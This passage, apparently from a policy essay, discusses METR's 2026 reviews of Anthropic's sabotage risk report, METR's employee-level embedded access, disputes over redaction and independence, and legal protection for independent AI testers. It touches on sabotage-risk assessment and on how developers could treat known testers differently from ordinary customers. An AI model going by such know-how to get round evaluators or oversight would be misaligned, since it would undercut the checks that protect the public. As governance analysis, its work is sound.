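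METR's reviews in 2026 also relied on different amounts of evidence. Anthropic provided an unredacted report and other materials for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) in March. It also shared additional non-public materials for the May review, but not for the October one. If METR raised fewer objections in October than in May, the reason could be a better report, a different subject or less to examine. A series of reviews is therefore a poor measure of progress, even when the same organisation writes them all.

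The May review does show how a reviewer can record changes. METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate, and Anthropic planned to revise its report. METR published its original review beside an updated one, with an appendix on the differences, and recommended that readers use the original. Readers could see both what Anthropic first submitted and the corrected version.

### Working inside the company

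On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff are taking part, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The terms, as described by Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, are much stronger than those for the October review:

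- METR's team gets company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors.
- Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues.
- METR publishes its own assessments, and Anthropic can't veto them.
- Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture.
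- METR can describe the redactions publicly and say whether it considers them justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover.

An insider could find out things about model cards that nobody outside can, such as how many versions of a test the developer tried before choosing one, which checkpoint produced a score, and whether anyone ran the old model on the new test and left out the result. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which announced a similar arrangement with the consulting firm, adds that embedded evaluators can watch models develop during training and identify blind spots.

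METR's first large study from inside Anthropic examined the speed of AI research, not safety scores. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks there and held around fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Even with that access, METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speedup fell to 1.4-fold when METR included other developers' models. METR said this might be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others.

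The redactions in that study seem to have been broader than the October terms allow. METR states that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just preset categories of it. The study began in August, so it may have followed earlier terms. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued in September that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place in large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its regulator.

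The October announcement partly answers this criticism, because METR can now publish findings that Anthropic dislikes. But the announcement doesn't make the team larger or more distant from the people it assesses. Gyges's objection is strongest if readers treat METR as a regulator rather than a source of evidence. A small team with good access can still find things that a model card leaves out, and readers can judge its work by what it publishes.

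Funding is also unsettled, as Anthropic acknowledges. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the study but received free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. That rule is sensible, but an evaluator without shares can still lose a great deal if it offends its partner. Anthropic also acknowledges that there is no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

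An embedded team also sees one company at a time. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot that assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same month. Repeating such an exercise with the same questions and similar access would be more useful for judging progress than four separate arrangements on different terms. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, said of the METR arrangement that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

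### What developers can reasonably keep secret

Anthropic gives two main reasons for not publishing everything: some information could help malicious people, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. In November, a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions in METR's study. In reply, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused to provide the unredacted study but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

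These are good reasons to hide some things. A developer that published its jailbreak prompts would make them useless as a test, and nobody should publish working instructions for a biological weapon. Outsiders withhold such material too. In 2024 the British institute kept its biology results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet private, and GAO did not publish its techniques. But a developer can keep its prompts secret and still disclose how many there are, when it last changed them, which grader it used and how an older model scored on the new set. Readers need those facts to compare two cards, and publishing them would rarely help an attacker or a competitor.

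In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) applies the same standard to evaluators. If they enter a company and publish only a verdict, nobody can tell whether they did the work well, and a company could choose friendly evaluators without readers noticing. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence and method as possible so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. She admits that METR, where she works, doesn't fully meet this standard. In a report on an incident at Hugging Face, METR described its methods but did not share its prompts or code.

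Cotra also doubts that checking developers' claims should come first, because most claims about loss of control are too vague to prove or disprove. Claims that a new model is "safer" have the same problem until the developer says which results they rest on. An outsider can check a more specific claim, such as that failures on version 3 of a named test fell from 9% to 7%.

### Protecting independent testers

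Outsiders who test without the developer's cooperation avoid vetoes and redactions, but their account limits what they can see. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, told GAO that it applies different moderation policies to registered, paying US customers. GAO's investigators had used a paid account. A tester with a free account or in another country might have got different answers from the same model. Anyone who repeats such a test should record the type of account, the country and the date, and use the same type of account for both models.

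Testers can also lose their accounts. One company suspended GAO's covert account after the tests ended. If it had done so midway, GAO's results would have been incomplete, and an academic in the same position might have had to abandon the study. Several providers' terms of service could also be read as forbidding benchmarks, as noted in the discussion of model versions.

Abraham and Bucknall's proposal to legally protect good-faith benchmarking would reduce the threat of legal action. Many software companies promise not to sue security researchers who follow published rules for finding and reporting flaws. Similar rules for AI could require testers to report dangerous failures privately, keep hazardous answers out of their publications and avoid harming other users. Companies could still close testers' accounts, so the rules would also need a quick way to restore access.

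Registering testers in advance would make suspensions easier to prevent, but the developer would know which accounts belong to testers. It could then relax its filters for them, or be more careful with them than with other customers. Covert tests like GAO's avoid this. A rule could let testers identify themselves afterwards and require the developer to restore their accounts. This would protect testers while still letting them test the product that ordinary customers use.
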